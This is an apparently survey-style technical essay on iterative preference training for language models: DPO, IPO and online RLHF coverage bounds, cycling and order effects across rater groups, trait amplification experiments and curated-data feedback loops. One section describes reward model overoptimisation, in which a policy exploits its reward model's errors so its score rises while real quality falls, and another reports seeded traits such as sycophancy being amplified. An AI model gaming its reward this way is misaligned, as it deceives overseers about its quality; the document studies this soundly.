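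A small example shows why the offline methods need global coverage. The reference policy produces replies A and B with 50% probability each and never produces reply C. Raters like A and B equally. DPO's loss depends only on how far the ratios π/π₀ for A and B differ, so a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% has the same loss as one that gives them 5%, 5% and 90%. The second policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, because it produces C and the reference policy never does. DPO is derived from an objective that penalises this divergence, but its loss on the recorded pairs doesn't prevent it.

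Song and colleagues prove that without global coverage, DPO can return a policy with an objective value of minus infinity, even if its implied scores are accurate on the reference policy's responses. The same can happen with IPO. They also prove that with global coverage, DPO's shortfall from the best possible objective value is at most proportional to C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of its implied scores on those responses.

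Online RLHF needs only local coverage, provided that the reward model's outputs stay between −R and R. The KL divergence of the trained policy is then at most 2R/η, because beyond that the penalty would exceed any possible gain in reward. The bound on the policy's shortfall has the same form as DPO's but uses the local constant, which is never larger than the global one. The local constant can still be enormous, because a limit on the average divergence allows a huge ratio on a response that the policy rarely produces.

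Song and colleagues tested whether the penalty on fresh samples matters in practice by adding it to DPO without collecting new ratings, a method they call hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%, averaged over three seeds. They also tested a general chat model based on Llama 3. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. Both methods improved the model on AlpacaEval 2.0, HyPO slightly more.

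These results favour online training for a developer who wants to stay close to the reference policy, but they don't show that it can discover new preferences. The online methods in this analysis use new samples from the policy without showing them to any rater. The optimal policy also gives no probability to replies that the reference policy never produces, so a method can reach the optimum without learning whether raters would have liked those replies.

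## How one round's choices change the next round's candidates

The calculations so far use a fixed mix of candidates, but in repeated rounds each updated policy generates some or all of the next candidates. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) treats this feedback loop as a game between the policy and the reward model. Chen and colleagues analyse a simpler loop in which IPO or DPO updates the policy directly. They find that the policy can settle, cycle or end up producing one reply almost every time.

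### The repeated update

The model keeps the assumptions of the one-round analysis, including unlimited data. Three settings link one round to the next.

- α, between 0 and 1, is how far the reference policy follows the current policy. At 0 the reference never changes. At 1 each round penalises only movement away from the previous round's policy. (The strength of typicality bias, written with the same letter earlier, is unrelated.)
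- λ is the on-policy share of the candidates. The rest come from a fixed source, such as an older model.
- β is the strength of the update, equal to 1/η as before.

Write π₀ for the original reference policy and ν for the fixed source. The reference in round *t* is then proportional to π_t^α · π₀^(1−α), and the candidate mix is μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)ν. Putting both into the IPO solution gives

π_{t+1}(i) ∝ π_t(i)^α · π₀(i)^(1−α) · e^(β(Pμ_t)_i)

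The update is easier to follow in log-odds. For any two responses *i* and *j*,

new log-odds = α · (current log-odds) + (1 − α) · (original reference log-odds) + β · (lead of *i* over *j*)

where the lead is *i*'s average win rate against the sampled candidates minus *j*'s. Earlier choices can therefore reach a later round by two routes. They change the current policy's odds, which carry over if α is above 0, and they change the candidates, which can alter the lead if λ is above 0.

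*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes DICE, a real pipeline with α = 1, built from models that had already had one round of DPO. Each further round samples several replies from the latest policy, scores them with the model's own implicit reward and no rater, pairs the best with the worst, and runs DPO with the latest policy as both starting point and reference. DICE also mixes in some of the original preference pairs, which loosely resembles a λ below 1. In the first of these further rounds, the chosen replies were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. DICE includes a length penalty, partly because each round would otherwise reinforce long replies and produce longer candidates for the next.

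Unlike many pipelines, the repeated-update model uses only the current round's choices in each update. A developer who retrains on all the comparisons so far, as Anthropic did, gives early raters a more direct influence than they have in this model.

### How a small majority grows

If there are only two possible replies and raters prefer the frank one 55% of the time, the frank reply wins 50% of comparisons against a frank candidate, and the other reply wins 45%. Against a candidate that isn't frank, the frank reply wins 55% and the other reply wins 50%. The frank reply leads by 5 points in both cases, so the mix of candidates makes no difference in this example, and each round adds 0.05β to the frank reply's log-odds. The table shows the frank reply's share with β at 10, starting from a policy and a reference that each give the two replies equal probability.

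| α | After 1 round | After 6 rounds | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 62% | 91% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 62% | 95% | 100% |

For α below 1, the log-odds approach those of the original reference plus 0.05β/(1 − α). A single round with a KL penalty 1/(1 − α) times weaker would give the same result. At α = 0.9, the penalty is in effect ten times weaker than the one the developer set, although no single round appears to make a large change.

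Chen and colleagues prove a version for longer lists. They assume that preferences are strongly transitive and that each response does strictly better than the one ranked just below it against at least one opponent. At α = 1, the best response's probability tends to 1, and after some point entropy falls in every round. With α below 1, no response's probability reaches zero, but the best response's probability can be close to 1 if β/(1 − α) is large enough.

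Their claim that on-policy sampling adds to this concentration needs more care. With two replies, λ has no effect at all. With more, it matters only through the leads, so the result depends on whether the better reply gets its extra wins against the candidates that the policy favours. The theorem says that the best response's share eventually stays above

1 − 1 / (e^(βλδ/(2(1−α))) − 1)

Here δ is 1 − λ times the smallest difference in average win rate against the fixed source between neighbours in the ranking. So δ falls to zero as the candidates become fully on-policy, and the bound is then uninformative. The formula also omits the original reference's odds, which the corresponding DPO theorem includes.

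The same omission affects the paper's practical conclusion that a more diverse reference policy can't fundamentally prevent the concentration, because repeated rounds dilute the policy's influence. This is right when α = 1, but when α is below 1, the original reference log-odds remain in the limit at full strength. If β/(1 − α) is large, raters' preferences outweigh those log-odds but don't remove them.

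### When the loop goes round in circles

Now suppose that raters prefer the frank reply to the gentle questions, the gentle questions to plain encouragement, and plain encouragement to the frank reply. A policy that mostly gives frank advice produces mostly frank candidates. Plain encouragement beats those, so the update makes it more common. Once plain encouragement is common, the gentle questions win, and once they are common, the frank reply wins again.

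Let each of the three preferences have probability ½ + a, and let the reference policy and the fixed source be even. The even policy then reproduces itself, but Chen and colleagues prove that small deviations from it grow whenever

α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1

Near the even policy, each round rotates the deviation and multiplies its size by the square root of the left-hand side. With 70% majorities (a = 0.2), fully on-policy candidates and a fixed reference, the deviation grows only if β exceeds about 8.7. At α = 0.9, the threshold falls to about 3.8, and at α = 1 the deviation grows for any positive β. With α and λ both at 1 and β at 8, a small deviation grows by 36% a round and completes a circle in about eight rounds.

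DPO becomes unstable more easily because its fitted scores respond about four times as strongly as win rates do when preferences are nearly even. In the corresponding condition, 16a²β²λ²/3 takes the place of a²β²λ²/3. At β = 10, which matches the η of 0.1 in Dong and colleagues' work, a cycle of 55% majorities would be enough to cause instability, even with a fixed reference. If only a tenth of the candidates were on-policy, the majorities would have to exceed 93%.

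A separate theorem guarantees that repeated IPO converges to a single policy from any start, for any preferences, if

α + (βλ/2) · ‖P − ½‖ < 1

The norm ‖P − ½‖ measures how far the preference matrix is from indifference. It is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector after ½ is subtracted from every entry. For the 70% cycle it is about 0.35, so the guarantee covers any β below 5.8 when α is 0 and λ is 1.

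Chen and colleagues call this a conservative rule, and even with two replies it excludes settings where the loop settles. If raters prefer one reply 60% of the time, with λ at 1 and β at 10, the theorem covers only α below 0.5, although the log-odds formula shows that the loop settles for every α below 1. With four replies and no knowledge of the preferences, the theorem would require β below 1.33 even with a fixed reference, which is a much stronger KL penalty than developers usually apply. The paper's advice based on the theorem is still reasonable. A developer who sees cycling can weaken the updates, use fewer on-policy candidates or anchor the reference more firmly.

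### Simulations built from real ratings

To test whether these patterns extend beyond hand-picked matrices, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, in which each response has scores for five qualities, including coherence and verbosity. They took 7,497 prompts with four responses each. For every pair of responses, they picked one of the five qualities at random and converted the score difference into a preference probability with σ. Using different qualities for different pairs can create cycles, and it did for 118 prompts (1.6%). Another 4,924 prompts gave strongly transitive matrices. They excluded the remaining third, which were neither cyclic nor strongly transitive.

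Each run started from a uniform policy and repeated IPO for 3,000 rounds on one matrix. On the cyclic matrices, the policy fluctuated more over time as α or βλ rose, though the amount varied widely between matrices. On the strongly transitive matrices, the entropy of the final policy fell to nearly zero at high settings. In one example, raising α to 0.95 left all the probability on the best response.

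These results support the theory qualitatively, but the aggregate runs varied only β and kept λ at 0.5, so they don't isolate the effect of on-policy sampling. One reported case of lasting oscillation, with α at 0.9 and βλ at 0.4, is also hard to reconcile with the model. Linearising the update shows that at these settings, small deviations from the fixed point shrink by at least 5% a round for any four-response matrix, so oscillations near it should die out.

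The simulations do not include a language model, and the cycles come from choosing qualities at random. The 1.6% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often people's own preferences form cycles.

### Two groups of raters in two orders

The same update can show how collection order matters when nobody's preferences change. Let A be the frank reply to the café question, B encouragement, and C the question about what the sister hopes for. Two groups of raters each supply one round of choices:

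- Group 1 prefers A to B and A to C 90% of the time, and is evenly split between B and C.
- Group 2 prefers B to A 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time.

Set α and λ to 1 and β to 8, and start from an even policy.

| | Group 1 first | Group 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| Policy after one round (A, B, C) | 92%, 4%, 4% | 5%, 75%, 20% |
| Chance that C appears in the next set of four | 14% | 59% |
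| Policy after both rounds (A, B, C) | 49%, 46%, 5% | 57%, 34%, 9% |

Group 1 has the same effect in either order. It gives A a 40-point lead over every other reply, so it always multiplies A's odds by e^3.2, or about 24.5.

Group 2's effect depends on how common C is among the candidates it judges. Its lead for B over A is 40 points when the opponent is A or B but only 20 when the opponent is C, so the average lead is 0.4 − 0.2μ_C, where μ_C is C's share of the candidates. If group 2 goes first, a third of the candidates are C, and B's odds against A rise 14-fold. If it goes second, group 1 has already made C rare, and B's odds rise 23-fold. C's odds against A rise 3.8-fold when group 2 goes first but only 2.4-fold when it goes second. Each group's favourite therefore ends with a larger share when that group goes last.

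At α = 1, the order of the rounds can matter only if some group's lead depends on the opposing reply. With just two replies it never does, as the 55% example showed, so the rounds add up to the same total in any order. Order also has no effect for DPO with unlimited data if each group's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, because each round then adds fixed scores whatever the candidates. Group 2's preferences don't fit the model. Its 60% majorities for B over C and for C over A would imply 69% for B over A, but the actual figure is 90%.

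With α below 1, order matters even for two replies, because later groups have more influence. Suppose one group prefers A to B 90% of the time and another prefers B to A just as often, with β still at 8. At α = 1 their rounds cancel out. At α = 0.5 the first round's effect has halved by the end of the second, so A finishes with 17% if its supporters went first and 83% if they went last. The moving reference alone causes this effect, which would occur even if every rater saw the same candidates.

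### Why an early difference can fade

A gap after two rounds may not last. Suppose that, from some point on, the same mixed population of raters answers in every round, so the preference matrix stays the same. If α is below 1 and every response keeps a positive probability, only one policy can stay unchanged from one round to the next. Chen and colleagues prove this where their convergence condition holds. The derivation here isn't from their paper and doesn't need that condition.

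If the policy *u* reproduces itself, the update equation rearranges to

(1 − α)(log u − log π₀) = βλPu + β(1 − λ)Pν + constant

with the same constant for every response. Suppose that a second policy *v* also reproduces itself. Subtracting its equation removes the reference policy and the fixed source:

(1 − α)(log u − log v) = βλP(u − v) + constant

Now multiply the equation for each response *i* by u_i − v_i and add up the results. The constant drops out because both sets of probabilities sum to one. The matrix P consists of ½ in every position plus a skew-symmetric part, in which the entry for *i* against *j* is minus the entry for *j* against *i*. The halves drop out for the same reason as the constant, and in the skew-symmetric part the two terms for each pair cancel. That leaves

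(1 − α) · Σ_i (u_i − v_i)(log u_i − log v_i) = 0

No term in this sum can be negative, because the logarithm is larger for whichever probability is larger, so the sum is zero only if *u* and *v* are the same policy. At least one such policy exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, since the log-odds stay bounded when α is below 1.

When all candidates are on-policy, the fixed point is the equilibrium of the game used in Nash learning from human feedback, in which two policies compete to produce the preferred response and each is subject to a KL penalty. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) states that this game has a unique equilibrium and writes it in the same form, as the reference log-probabilities plus a term linear in the opponent's policy.

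*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same cancellation and also gives a convergence rate. In the present notation, each on-policy round reduces the KL divergence from the equilibrium to at most α times its previous value, provided that β² is no more than 4α(1 − α). This guarantee never covers a β above 1. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a similar limit for simple self-play, which may need a strong penalty to converge because the policy it competes against changes at every step. The paper removes this requirement by dividing training into a series of more strongly regularised games.

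For the two groups, uniqueness means the order effect can disappear. Suppose that after their separate rounds, every later round draws half its raters from each group, and the developer lowers α to 0.5 with the even policy as the original reference. A's share starts at 49% in one run and 57% in the other. The gap between the runs falls from 8.4 points to 1.8 after three more rounds and to 0.5 after five, and both runs approach 49% A, 42% B and 9% C.

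If α had stayed at 1, the gap would have widened slightly and never closed. The pooled raters like C least, so C dies out in both runs. They split evenly between A and B, so the odds between those two stop changing once C is gone. A finishes with about 53% in one run and 66% in the other.

### What makes an order effect last

When the reference doesn't fully follow the policy, one round's choices can have a lasting effect only if a condition of the uniqueness argument fails or training stops before the loop settles.

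A finite sample can leave out a response entirely. Suppose whichever group goes second in the order example rates only ten sets of four responses. If group 1 went first, there is a 22% chance that C appears in none of them. If group 2 went first, the chance is about 0.01%. The update equation uses exact win rates, which require raters to compare every response, however rare, but a response that nobody sees has no measured win rate.

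Truncation could make the loss systematic. If the first token determined the kind of reply, top-p sampling at 0.95 would keep only two of the three replies after group 1's round, because A and either of the others together have 96% of the probability. The discarded reply might be B, group 2's favourite. After group 2's round, the same setting would barely keep all three. The noisy simulations in Chen and colleagues' paper don't test this kind of loss, because they estimated each preference from five simulated choices at the start of a run and kept that estimate for all 3,000 rounds, however rare a response became.

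Raters may also change between rounds, in which case no single matrix describes the whole loop and the last groups to answer have the most influence. With two replies and α at 0.5, the first of six rounds has 1/32 of the weight of the last. This still counts as path dependence, unlike drift in individual raters' labels. For such drift, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests calibration tasks and periodic audits.

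Training may stop before the policy settles. With two replies and α at 0.9, 53% of an initial difference in log-odds remains after six rounds, the number Llama 3 had, compared with 1.6% when α is 0.5. If the loop cycles, the policy never settles, so the final policy depends on the round in which the developer stops.

A fourth possibility, generalisation between responses, can produce a permanent effect even with unlimited data, a fixed reference and raters who never change after the first round. The uniqueness argument assumes that training can adjust each response separately, but a real network tends to move similar replies together. In a constructed example, a policy chooses between a blunt, a mixed and a gentle reply and has only one adjustable parameter, θ. Training multiplies both the odds of gentle against mixed and the odds of mixed against blunt by e^θ. Raters prefer the blunt reply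 to the mixed one 90% of the time, prefer the gentle reply to the mixed one equally often, and are evenly split between blunt and gentle. These preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, but no value of θ can express them.

Let α be 0, λ be 1, β be 10 and the reference even. Minimising the IPO loss over the dial's setting gives

next θ = 4 · sinh θ / (cosh θ + 2)

The policy's setting stays the same from one round to the next at three values, 0, about 3.6 and about −3.6. The setting at 0 is unstable, so even a tiny tilt in either direction grows. Once the policy leans towards gentleness, most of the informative pairs compare a gentle reply with a mixed one, and the network learns the raters' dislike of the mixed reply as a preference for gentleness.

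Suppose a different group of raters judges the first round and prefers the gentler reply in any pair 60% of the time. After that round, 56% of replies are gentle and 15% are blunt. Five more rounds with the evenly split raters raise the gentle share to 92%, and it eventually levels off at 97%. If the first group had preferred the blunter reply by the same margin, the blunt share would have ended at 97%. The reference never changes, so the first group affects later rounds only through the candidates. A policy that could adjust each reply's probability separately would have ended with blunt and gentle replies equally likely. Real networks have far more than one adjustable parameter, so the example shows only that a lasting effect is possible.

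### When on-policy rounds speed up learning

Collecting choices on the policy's own replies can also make the data more informative. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated DPO with a fixed reference policy and fully on-policy candidates, so α is 0 and λ is 1. Each round fits the policy to a new batch of choices. The goal is to reach the target policy, which is the exact optimum for the raters' scores and the chosen penalty.

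Suppose the reference policy asks about the sister's hopes in 2% of its replies, while the target would ask in 40%. If the first batch is large enough to move the policy near the target, the share of pairs in which only one reply asks this question rises from 3.9% to 48%, and the same number of raters can then measure the preference much more precisely. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle. With a large enough batch, each update moves the policy into a region around the target where every policy supplies better data than was guaranteed in the previous region.

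Their measure of coverage concerns features, numerical descriptions of each response. It compares how much the features vary among the sampling policy's responses with how much they vary among the target's. The constant C is the worst such ratio over all policies within the starting distance of the target. Leaving out constants, repeated on-policy rounds need about

C · ln(1/ε)

comparisons to bring the error down to ε. For any method that samples only from the reference policy, they prove a worst-case requirement of about

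C / ε²

With C at a million and ε at 0.01, these come to roughly 4.6 million and 10 billion comparisons. The advantage can't hold for arbitrarily small errors, because raters' choices are noisy and a batch of *n* choices can't estimate a parameter with an error much smaller than 1/√n. The comparison is also between worst cases, since the lower bound assumes a reference policy chosen to be as unhelpful as possible.

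The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the same scores throughout.
- The policy's log-probabilities depend linearly on known features, apart from the reference policy's contribution and normalisation, and some setting of the weights gives the target exactly.
- The target's own responses still vary in every feature.
- Each batch exceeds a threshold set by C, which can grow exponentially with the distance between the reference policy and the target.

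There is a further assumption about how coverage grows with distance, but it is mild because a simple upper bound always satisfies it.

These conditions explain why the result doesn't contradict the cycles and lasting order effects above. The Bradley-Terry model rules out cycles, and the one-dial example fails the requirement that the policy family contain the target. With a single set of scores, every round has the same target, so earlier rounds can affect the final policy only through sampling error. If two groups with different Bradley-Terry scores took turns, then with unlimited data the policy would end at the target of whichever group came last.

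The batch-size condition matters for rare replies. Kim and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, in the worst case, any learner starting from the reference policy needs roughly as many samples as the coverage constant, whether or not it works in rounds. Those proofs use a policy so skewed that it is unlikely to produce the best response even once. On-policy sampling can quickly make a promising reply more common after raters have seen it, but it doesn't help them find one quickly.

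Better coverage of the target can also mean less variety among the candidates. Suppose the first raters dislike the question about the sister's hopes, and it appears in only 0.1% of replies from the target for their preferences. On-policy rounds will approach that target efficiently, and sets of four candidates will then include the question 0.4% of the time, down from 7.8% under the original reference policy. If the next raters would like the question, they will have almost no chance to choose it.

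## What experiments with repeated rounds show

In the repeated-update model, a small preference compounds if each round builds on the last policy, and levels off if every round starts from the same model. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained language models under both conditions in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. Most of their runs were close to idempotent, meaning that repeating the training changed little further. The main exception was repeated DPO.

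### Seeding a trait and repeating the training

Roe and colleagues first gave each model one of seven traits by training it on a small set of examples. The traits included superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical and effusive tone ("bliss"), hopelessness, sycophancy and misanthropy. Starting with the seeded model, each model then generated training data for the next. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the seeded model's.

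The experiments used three training settings, which were supervised fine-tuning, document training and DPO. In supervised fine-tuning, each model learned to imitate its predecessor's answers to everyday requests for advice. In document training, each model learned from texts its predecessor had written from neutral openings, such as a headline about a science competition. In these two settings, training normally restarted from the initial model every round, so only the generated text carried the trait forward.

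Supervised fine-tuning sometimes amplified a trait, but tiny changes could reverse the result. The "lucky" trait grew stronger with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 sampled answers per round, but faded almost to nothing by the sixth round with 26 seed examples. More data made the outcome steadier but not more extreme. With 250 or 1,000 sampled answers per round, the score for the "bliss" trait stayed roughly constant, and in one set of runs the trait persisted for at least 20 rounds.

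Document training amplified a trait in 12 of 270 trials: five for bliss, two for misalignment and five for pessimism about Nvidia shares. In the clearest cases, training on 30 documents per round amplified the trait, but training on 50 did not. Models whose traits were amplified in these two settings usually became less coherent. One model reached nearly the maximum score by answering mostly in emojis.

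### When DPO continues from the previous model

For DPO, Roe and colleagues paired a reply from the latest model with one from the initial model. They always labelled the latest model's reply as chosen and the initial model's as rejected, without anyone comparing the two. This preference for recent outputs was an assumption meant to imitate users whose tastes follow the model.

In one version, each round started from the previous round's model and used that model as the reference policy. This corresponds to α = 1 in the repeated-update model. On Qwen3-4B, "lucky" grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per round, at all five penalty strengths. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all.

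In the other version, every round restarted from the initial model and used that model as the reference policy, as with α = 0. The traits then mostly stayed level or faded. The only exception used a large dataset in each round and a learning rate that never decreased, and its score stopped rising after the second round.

The equations predict this pattern, but the two versions differ in both the starting weights and the reference policy, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Continuing from the previous weights is not enough by itself to cause amplification. It had no clear amplifying effect in document training, and it made little difference to the overall pattern for hopelessness in supervised fine-tuning. Unlike both methods, DPO uses rejected replies. Imitation pulls a model towards its predecessor's level, while DPO also pushes it away from the model that wrote the rejected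 replies, which can carry it past its predecessor. "Lucky" still grew when the rejected replies came from the model just before the one that wrote the chosen replies.

A person with fixed tastes might like a little more optimism and then dislike the next increase. The amplification would then stop, because that person would no longer consistently choose the more optimistic reply. The experiment is good evidence that the effect of a consistent preference accumulates when training continues from the previous model, but it doesn't show how often real raters are that consistent.

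The amplified DPO models mostly remained coherent, although their sentences became much shorter. Their next-token choices at first grew more varied as "lucky" became more common, and narrowed sharply only in the three runs that lost coherence, which combined weak penalties with many pairs. Again, variety of wording did not reliably indicate what the replies recommended.

### Recovering from an early mistake

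An early round can also do lasting damage when the rater never changes. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied overoptimisation across repeated rounds. In overoptimisation, the policy learns to exploit errors in its reward model, so its score on that model keeps rising while raters would judge its replies to be getting worse.

A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model replaced the raters and supplied preferences on 1,000 instructions per round. Reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters learned to predict those preferences. The policy had 410 million parameters. Each run had four rounds of fresh candidates, reward-model training and PPO, and most configurations had eight random seeds.

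Repeating the rounds reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. After one round, the policies that had moved furthest from the starting model got negative gold scores. By the fourth round, this no longer happened with any way of combining the preference data. The gains became smaller after the third round.

Wolf and colleagues found that training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best, but by the fourth round this took four times as much data as training on the latest batch alone. When they drew a sample from all rounds that was no larger than one batch, training on it worked only slightly better than training on the latest batch. Most of the benefit of pooling therefore seems to come from having more comparisons, not from old comparisons being especially informative.

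The policy each round started from mattered more for recovery. Runs that restarted from the supervised fine-tuned model in each round were the most robust. Runs that continued from the latest policy could not recover after overoptimising again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Runs that restarted kept improving with the same method of sampling the data. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, because so much optimisation had left the policy's replies too similar for training to find better ones.

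The experiments also tested a compromise, which started each round from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final weights. Performance improved steadily, especially with the larger reward model, but the method could not recover the runs that had overoptimised most badly.

These simulations used a single judge throughout, so they don't test whether the order of raters matters. They show that a new batch of accurate choices may fail to correct an earlier mistake if the policy can no longer generate useful alternatives. Restarting makes recovery easier but discards any progress in the policy's weights.

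### Retraining on the replies that users pick

Developers can also train on the outputs users choose, without the ones they reject. Image generators, for example, often offer four pictures, and the one a user picks may enter a later training set. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse this process mathematically in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

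Users see K candidates from the current model and pick each with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its score. This extends the Bradley-Terry model to larger sets. The next model learns to reproduce the distribution of the picked candidates. As K grows very large, the update becomes

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · e^(r(x)) / Z_t

where Z_t makes the probabilities sum to one. Repeating it for T rounds multiplies each starting probability by e^(T·r(x)), apart from normalisation. That is the optimum of the usual KL-penalised objective with η = 1/T, so ten rounds of picking favourites have the same effect as RLHF with η at 0.1.

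Ferbach and colleagues prove that, with any number of candidates K of at least 2, repeated retraining on only the picked candidates moves all the probability onto the highest-scoring responses. Responses that tie for the top score keep their original relative probabilities. The theorem assumes fixed preferences, unlimited data, a model that can represent any distribution, and a starting model that gives the best responses some probability.

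Smaller candidate sets slow the process. Suppose users prefer frank advice about the café to gentle advice 55% of the time, and the model starts by giving each equally often. After ten rounds, frank advice makes up 73% of replies if users choose from pairs and 88% if they choose from very large sets.

Adding fixed reference data in every round prevents complete concentration. A second theorem limits how far the model can move from the reference distribution if the loop starts there and picked candidates make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates in each set. With sets of four and 10% picked candidates, the KL divergence never exceeds about 0.41. Another theorem shows that the average of e^r still ends above its level in the reference data.

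The experiments in this study used artificial data and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the score was a classifier's probability for "airplane", airplanes dominated the generated images within ten rounds. When the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it recognised, the class shares also became uneven, although this score favoured no particular class. Mixing in real photographs kept the shares roughly even.

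The retraining formula can also be used to calculate the effect of order. Suppose one group prefers frank advice 90% of the time, another prefers gentle advice 90% of the time, and each supplies one round of choices. The model starts with equal shares of frank and gentle replies. The table gives the final share of frank replies. In the lower two rows, half of each round's training data comes from a fixed, even mix of the two.

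| Candidates and training data | Frank supporters first | Frank supporters last |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, picked replies only | 53% | 47% |
| Very large sets, picked replies only | 50% | 50% |
| Pairs, half reference data | 45% | 55% |
| Very large sets, half reference data | 35% | 65% |

With pairs and no reference data, the first group has a small advantage. Its choices move the policy by 20 percentage points, to 70%. Only 42% of the next pairs then contain one reply of each kind, down from 50%, so the second group can move the policy back by only 16.8 points. With very large candidate sets, this advantage disappears because the two groups' effects on the odds cancel exactly. Adding reference data gives the second group the advantage instead, because it dilutes the first group's influence in both rounds and the second group's in only one. Whether a group has more influence by answering early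 or late can therefore depend on how the developer builds the training set, even when each group's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model.

### Several preferences at once

Users usually score the same candidates differently. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, extend the theory to two groups of users. For each selection, they choose a group at random (the first with probability q), and that group picks from the candidates. The model then trains on all the selections together.

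They prove that, under certain conditions, both groups' favourite kinds of reply survive. The analysis is for very large candidate sets. In the long run, the first group's favourite kind keeps a share between

(q − κ₁) / (1 − κ₁) and q / (1 − κ₂)

κ₁ and κ₂ measure leakage, the extent to which one group's choices also reinforce the other group's favourites. Leakage shrinks exponentially as the groups' preferences move apart. With both values at 0.05 and groups of equal size, each favourite would keep a share of between 47% and 53%. As leakage disappears, the share approaches q.

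The proof also assumes that the share of every other kind of reply falls in every round, so it does not cover cases where a compromise is popular. Suppose each group prefers its own favourite to the other group's 95% of the time, and the two favourites have equal shares. A compromise's share would grow if each group preferred its favourite to the compromise less than about two-thirds of the time. In simulations with artificial two-dimensional data, the model settled on a compromise region when the two groups' favourite points were close together.

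The image experiment supports the claim that balanced preferences preserve more variety, but it doesn't reproduce the proportional shares. With two equally weighted preferences on CIFAR-10, the entropy of the classes after retraining was 1.10, compared with 0.03 for a single preference. When one preference had a weight of 30%, entropy was only 0.04, which means that a single class held about 99% of the images and the minority nearly disappeared. A 30–70 split between two classes would have given 0.61. Leakage or imperfect training may explain the gap.

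Falahati and colleagues also ran two experiments with text. In one, they retrained a small GPT-2 model on outputs selected for being close to either of two target lengths. The model's output lengths stayed more varied when the targets were further apart. In the other, they put Qwen2.5-1.5B through 30 rounds of supervised fine-tuning on its own selected outputs, using one reward model to score helpfulness and another to score safety. Selecting for either quality alone made the other worse, while an even mixture of the two kept both at competitive levels and preserved more variety in word pairs.

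These text experiments are closer to preference training than the image experiments, but both use automatic scores instead of human judgments. Both also mix the two preferences within every round, so a developer who consulted one group for several rounds before turning to the other might not get the same protection against collapse.

### Preferences that change with the model

In the work described so far, users' preferences stay fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), preferences also move towards whatever the model produces. The paper assumes this drift rather than measuring it, though it cites research in which biased writing assistants shifted users' opinions.

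With no reference data, the theory allows many outcomes, and in each the model produces a single response and users' preferences have aligned with it. A response will become the only one produced if it starts with a large enough share, preferences start close enough to it, and no other response looks identical to users. Early candidates could therefore affect the result permanently by changing what people want as well as what they see.

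A second theorem guarantees the same end result from any starting point if reference data make up enough of each training set. The guarantee requires more than five-sixths of the data to be reference data even if users choose almost at random. At the sharpness of choice that Wei and colleagues used in their main experiment, it would allow less than one part in ten billion of the training data to come from users' selections.

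That experiment also used CIFAR-10. When the training data contained only selected images, a starting preference for airplanes produced more than 95% airplanes after 20 rounds, and one for cats produced mostly cats. When 90% of the data was real photographs, both runs stayed close to an even mixture. The 10% share of selected images in these runs is about a billion times the theorem's limit, so the theorem doesn't explain this stability. It results mostly from the large share of real photographs. If those are evenly divided between ten classes, each class makes up between 9% and 19% of the training data whatever users select.

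The runs also provide little evidence about changing preferences, because preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round. After 20 rounds, the original preference still had about 82% of the weight. The two runs ended differently mainly because their users wanted different things from the start, which isn't path dependence in the sense used here.

In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analyse two models that train partly on each other's outputs. They prove that the pair reaches the same stable point whichever model updates first, provided that each round includes enough real data. This result covers the order of model updates, not the order in which raters answer. The proof also requires strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum and which large neural networks lack. They also find that, under some conditions, more selection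 by a model's own users leaves it less aligned with them, because that selection changes the other model, whose outputs the first model then trains on.

### A direct test of collection order

None of these experiments swaps the order of two groups of raters while keeping each group's preferences fixed. A direct test could start with two model judges whose instructions stay fixed, one told to favour frank advice and the other gentle advice.

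1. **Order:** each judge supplies three rounds of choices. The frank judge goes first in half the runs and last in the other half. Each judge always receives the same prompts and makes the same number of choices.
2. **Candidates:** in the frozen condition, the starting policy writes all the candidates before training begins. In the regenerated condition, the current policy writes the candidates for each round.
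3. **Seeds:** every run starts from the same policy but uses its own random seed from the first round onwards.
4. **Measurement:** a third judge, which receives no information about the order or condition, measures the share of frank replies on new prompts. The researchers also count how many kinds of advice appear in sets of four.

The researchers would also need runs in which the same judge, either the frank one or the gentle one, judges all six rounds. If both kinds of run gave much the same result, the candidates would probably be too similar for the model to learn either judge's preference, as in the fixed-judge experiment. Finding no effect of order would then be weak evidence that order doesn't matter.

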